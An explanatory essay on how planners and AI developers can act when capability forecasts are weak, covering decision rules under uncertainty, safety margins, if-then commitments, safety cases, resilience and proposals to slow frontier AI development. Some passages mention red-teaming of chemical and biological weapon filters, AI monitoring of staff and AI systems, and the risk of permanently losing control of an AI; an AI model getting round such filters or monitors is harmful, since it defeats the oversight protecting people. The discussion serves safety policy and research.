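The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much such a search has missed. It divides the number of task types found exactly once by the total number of tasks found. If a search produces 5,000 tasks and 400 of them are the only example of their type, the chance that the next task will be of a new type is about 400/5,000, or 8 per cent. The estimate falls as the search finds fewer new types. But a low estimate means only that this search has nearly stopped finding anything new. A search with a different model, different tools or more running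 time could still find new abilities.

No method can prove that a list of an AI system's abilities is complete, because a system lacks an ability only if no achievable set-up would bring it out. Testers would have to try every task with every combination of prompts, tools, extra training and running time, including techniques that are still unknown, as chain-of-thought prompting was in 2020.

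## How should a planner act when forecasts are weak and the record is incomplete?

A government or company often has to decide whether to pay for a safeguard before anyone knows when the danger will arrive. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make protection impossible. Bengio and colleagues restated the dilemma in 2026 and added that ineffective measures can become entrenched.

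*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't acceptable for severe harms, but that measures based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore addresses some risks now and leaves others until there is more evidence. This approach relies on the assumption that AI progress doesn't usually involve large jumps as long as its inputs grow continuously. Even if that is right, postponing a safeguard is safe only if the warning lasts longer than the time needed to build it. The best forecasts tested so far would give about 11 months of warning for abilities that small models don't yet show, so a safeguard that takes a year to build would come too late.

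### Three ways to choose under uncertainty

The usual rule in economics is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, the average of the possible costs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a month and prevents a $100 million loss if a dangerous ability arrives that month. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is $100 million times the monthly chance of arrival, so the safeguard pays for itself if that chance is above 1 per cent.

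Now suppose experts put the chance anywhere from 0.2 to 4 per cent a month, or about 2 to 39 per cent over a year. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.2 to 4 a month. If the planner considers only the two extreme estimates, the safeguard is worth buying as long as the higher one has at least a 21 per cent chance of being right. But under deep uncertainty, the people involved can't agree on how likely the higher estimate is to be right.

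Minimax regret does not use the weights. The planner chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest. The regret of an option is how much more it costs than the best choice would have cost, had the planner known the true chance. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, buying the safeguard costs 1 and waiting costs 0.2, so buying has a regret of 0.8. If the chance is 4 per cent, waiting costs 4 and buying costs 1, so waiting has a regret of 3. The greatest regret is smaller for buying, so the planner buys the safeguard.

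If the safeguard costs 5 a month instead, waiting is better at every probability in the range, because its expected cost never exceeds 4. Uncertainty about when an ability will arrive is therefore not always a reason for precaution.

Minimax regret is also very sensitive to extreme estimates. If one more expert puts the chance at 10 per cent, the greatest regret from waiting rises to 5, while the greatest regret from buying the safeguard is 4.8, so the rule switches from waiting to buying. People who use this rule will therefore argue about whose estimates to include in the range.

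The size of the loss matters as much as the timing. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, even the safeguard that costs 5 would pay for itself at 0.5 per cent a month. Two people can therefore agree on every capability forecast and still want opposite policies, if one fears human extinction and the other expects expensive but repairable damage.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for cases where people disagree about both the model and the probabilities. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, often thousands, without first agreeing on how likely each is. They look for the conditions under which a plan does badly, then improve the plan, often by adding warning signs to watch for and steps to take if those signs appear.

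In the example, suppose there is also a partial safeguard that costs 0.3 a month and prevents half the loss, and that the planner can tolerate a regret of up to 0.5 a month:

| Plan | Cost if the monthly chance is 0.2% | Cost at 1% | Cost at 4% | Greatest regret | Regret is tolerable if the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5% or more |
| Partial safeguard | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4% or less |
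| Waiting | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.5% or less |

No plan is tolerable across the whole range. But a planner could start with the partial safeguard, prepare the full one, and switch if evidence suggests the chance has risen above 2.4 per cent. This works only if the evidence arrives in time.

Minimizing expected cost is the best rule when people broadly agree on the probabilities, as insurers do about house fires. Minimax regret suits a single choice when people can agree only on a range of probabilities. Robust decision making suits plans that people can revise, as they can most AI policy, but it takes more work, and planners must still use judgement to make the final trade-off.

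### How wide a safety margin must be

A developer who plans to act on a warning sign needs a safety margin, which is the gap between the level of ability at which the developer acts and the level that would be dangerous. The margin has to cover growth between tests. Time horizons show how large that growth can be:

| Time between tests | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
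|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, the developer must act at about 14 hours, because a model just below that level could reach 40 by the next test. If the doubling time is 89 days, that threshold drops to just under 10 hours.

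The margin also has to cover the time needed to build the safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal on 19 February 2026 of finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. It reached the goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. The work still took seven and a half months, and a horizon that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 3.7 in that time. A developer who had started this work only after a warning sign would have needed that much extra margin.

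Measurement error widens the margin further. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an upper bound of 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate. A developer who allowed for an error of that size as well as six months of growth would have to act at about two and a half hours instead of 14. Leading models had passed that level by the end of 2025. When tests are imprecise, a strict margin can therefore require acting immediately, and the developer must decide whether the safeguard's benefits today outweigh its drawbacks.

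These margins assume steady growth. If a developer tests every two months and expects capability to double every four, a margin of 1.4 covers the expected growth between tests. But Forecasting AI Futures inferred that Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two, which at that doubling time is a more than fourfold increase. Testing checkpoints during training would shorten the time an unexpected gain can go unnoticed.

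### Acting when a test result crosses a line

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued for commitments triggered by test results. A developer promises to take a specified precaution if a model gains a specified ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that users couldn't easily get such help.

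Such a promise is attractive because most of the burden comes only if the ability appears. Someone who expects the ability next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can sign the same promise. But it is useful only if a test can detect the ability in time, people can agree that the model has reached the threshold, and the developer then responds adequately.

Anthropic faced these conditions in 2026 when applying a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect two years of normal progress in a single year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems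 likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Nobody could tell whether Anthropic had passed this twofold threshold. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

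In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Mowshowitz reports that after METR's wider study in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had now crossed it.

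The wider study didn't give a precise number either. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. A threshold of exactly two is a poor trigger for precautions when the estimate is so uncertain. A developer could instead add precautions in stages, for example at 1.25, 1.5 and 2, so that less depends on any one estimate.

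On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because a company can expect a doubling before any current model shows it.

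Acting on expectations is sensible when evidence arrives late. Benchmark scores show faster research only after it has produced a better model, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the expectation, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts METR saw. Zinner points out that the filing also doesn't name the future models or give a size or date for the speed-up.

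The planned response is also limited. Anthropic intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and progress reports that outsiders can review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

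Earlier versions of the policy included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The main weakness of voluntary triggers is that a company can rewrite them as it gets closer to meeting them. Anthropic's reason has some merit, though, because a pause by one company may do little for safety if a less careful rival takes the lead.

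### When nobody can rule an ability out

A developer can also take precautions until there is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they would help someone create biological weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year. Bengio and colleagues note that none of the companies could prove or rule out that its models posed this risk.

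OpenAI applied the same approach to hacking in 2026. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "critical", the level of its safety framework that calls for the strictest controls. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI gained more than three weeks of extra protection by acting before the evidence was conclusive.

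In the earlier example, OpenAI acted as if the higher estimates might be right. That makes sense for safeguards that cause little disruption, such as filters that block a narrow set of requests, but it is harder to justify for more disruptive ones, such as stopping a whole training programme. Since tests can rarely show that an ability is absent, a developer who must rule it out completely may never be able to lift the precautions.

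A more practical standard is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers use safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. A developer has to show only that the remaining risk is acceptable given the safeguards around a model, not that the model has no dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued for shared standards of this kind. In September 2026 he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on safety standards. In November he proposed that developers agree on how to test new models, and how to challenge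 the reasoning in each other's safety cases, before they first use a model. Checking before first use is stricter than checking before release, because companies now use their models internally for months before releasing them, and some of the accidents of 2026 happened in internal tests.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows how such an argument can fail. The report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Among other problems, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. By November, METR believed something like this was happening. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, such as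 internal tests and monitoring.

Later evidence supported the conclusion, but a developer who relies on a similarly weak argument for the next model may get the wrong answer. METR recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys, along with other indicators that would change earlier.

### Preparing society for harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour measures that don't depend on predicting particular abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually over decades, and that policymakers should focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. This could include securing important software, reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against disease. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one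 of them could then affect everyone.

Resilience has a clear advantage when the list of AI's abilities is incomplete. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether a criminal, a hostile government or an AI agent carried it out. One measure can also protect against several threats. In the earlier example, a safeguard that costs 5 a month isn't worth buying against one threat with a 4 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. If it also stops a second, equally likely threat that would cause the same loss, it prevents an expected loss of 8, so it is worth buying.

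But defences must be in place before the attack. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the best models' success rate at reproducing attacks on known software flaws rose from under 10 per cent to almost 30 per cent during 2025. The same skill helps defenders find and fix flaws, so it is unclear which side gains more. Attackers may be able to move faster. If 1,000 hospitals use a faulty program and 90 per cent install the fix within a month, the other 100 are still exposed.

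NDTV reports that Pachocki has offered a related reason to keep building powerful AI: defenders will need it against other AI systems. He also calls for slowdowns, so he evidently doesn't expect better defences to be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is most convincing when damage is limited and society can learn from it. It offers much less protection if people permanently lose control of an AI system, because there may be no chance to recover. They consider that outcome unlikely, so the disagreement is mostly about how large and how likely the worst loss is. Even someone who disagrees with them should want many of the same measures, since stronger defences are useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

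### Slowing development

If abilities are hard to predict, developers can slow progress so that less changes between tests. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 between tests six months apart. At half that pace, it would grow by a factor of only 1.7. Slowing down also gives people more time to build safeguards, and it works even for abilities nobody has thought of.

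In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for democratic governments and the industry to control the pace of AI together, and for the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written in November, outlines a five-part law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace the most advanced development more generally.

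Amodei thinks a pause in AI development is infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits, for example in medicine. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In METR's study, Anthropic had completed three internal models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If each model depended entirely on the one before it, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle from six weeks to eight and cut the pace by a quarter. The real effect should be smaller, because staff can keep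 working with the previous model during the wait. The wait may be more useful for testing a new model before it influences the next one than for slowing development.

Pachocki has proposed a limit based on pre-training loss instead of time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* says developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then set the next limit. On OpenAI's main evaluation text, a fixed sample of its own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.99, 0.91 or 0.8 typically gives the right token a probability of 37, 40 or 45 per cent, respectively.

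Researchers can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well, so a developer who set a limit on loss would know roughly when the next run would reach it. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer could keep to a limit of 0.70 without identifying these abilities.

However, nobody knows where a safe limit would be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The limit also misses improvements from later training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that developers measure loss on different texts, so one company's 0.70 isn't comparable with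 another's. Pachocki therefore wants to combine loss with other measures. His limit was a proposal that no companies had agreed to.

Getting an agreement may be the hardest part. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, walked staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses that getting all the leading developers to accept one will be difficult. If only some developers slow down, the others may catch up or overtake them, and the world gains less time than the careful companies lose.

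Mowshowitz supports a slowdown but doubts that Amodei's plan is strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously, and that tests and audits achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. He adds that companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they also want to protect trade secrets. His main complaint is that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes careful companies can make the risks very small.

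Others go further. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, and the AI Futures Project would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause is a safeguard with a large drawback, since it delays all the benefits of better AI, including medical ones. Whether it is justified depends more on the size of the feared loss than on exactly when an ability will arrive. Someone who thinks a pause would let China take the lead would also count that risk against it.

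### Planning for early and late arrival

In his review of the November forecasts, Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work if the crucial events happen in 2027 and include a fallback if they take longer. A government that assumes it has ten years may be unprepared if they happen next year, but if it assumes they will happen next year, it may use up its money and public trust on emergency measures and have little left if the danger comes in 2032.

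Preparing for both usually means doing each less thoroughly. Suppose an agency can spend its budget on quick measures, such as better monitoring, or on basic research that will take several years to pay off. Without any preparation the loss would be 100, and these invented figures show how much of it remains under each plan:

| Plan | Loss if the ability arrives early | Loss if it arrives late | Greatest regret |
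|---|---|---|---|
| Quick measures only | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Long-term research only | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Budget split between them | 60 | 35 | 20 |

The split plan has by far the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best plan in either case. It also has the lowest expected loss if the chance of early arrival is between about 27 and 64 per cent. The agency therefore needs only enough evidence to place the chance within that range, not a precise forecast. Splitting the budget works well here because, for each kind of work, the first half of the money achieves more than the second. If monitoring were useless without the full budget, the agency would have to choose between the two kinds of work.

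The range also shows when a better forecast would be worth paying for. A rise in the agency's estimate from 40 to 50 per cent wouldn't change its plan, but after a rise from 60 to 70 per cent it should put everything into quick measures. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters think it more likely than not. They disagree about the date, but with these figures most of them could still support the same budget.
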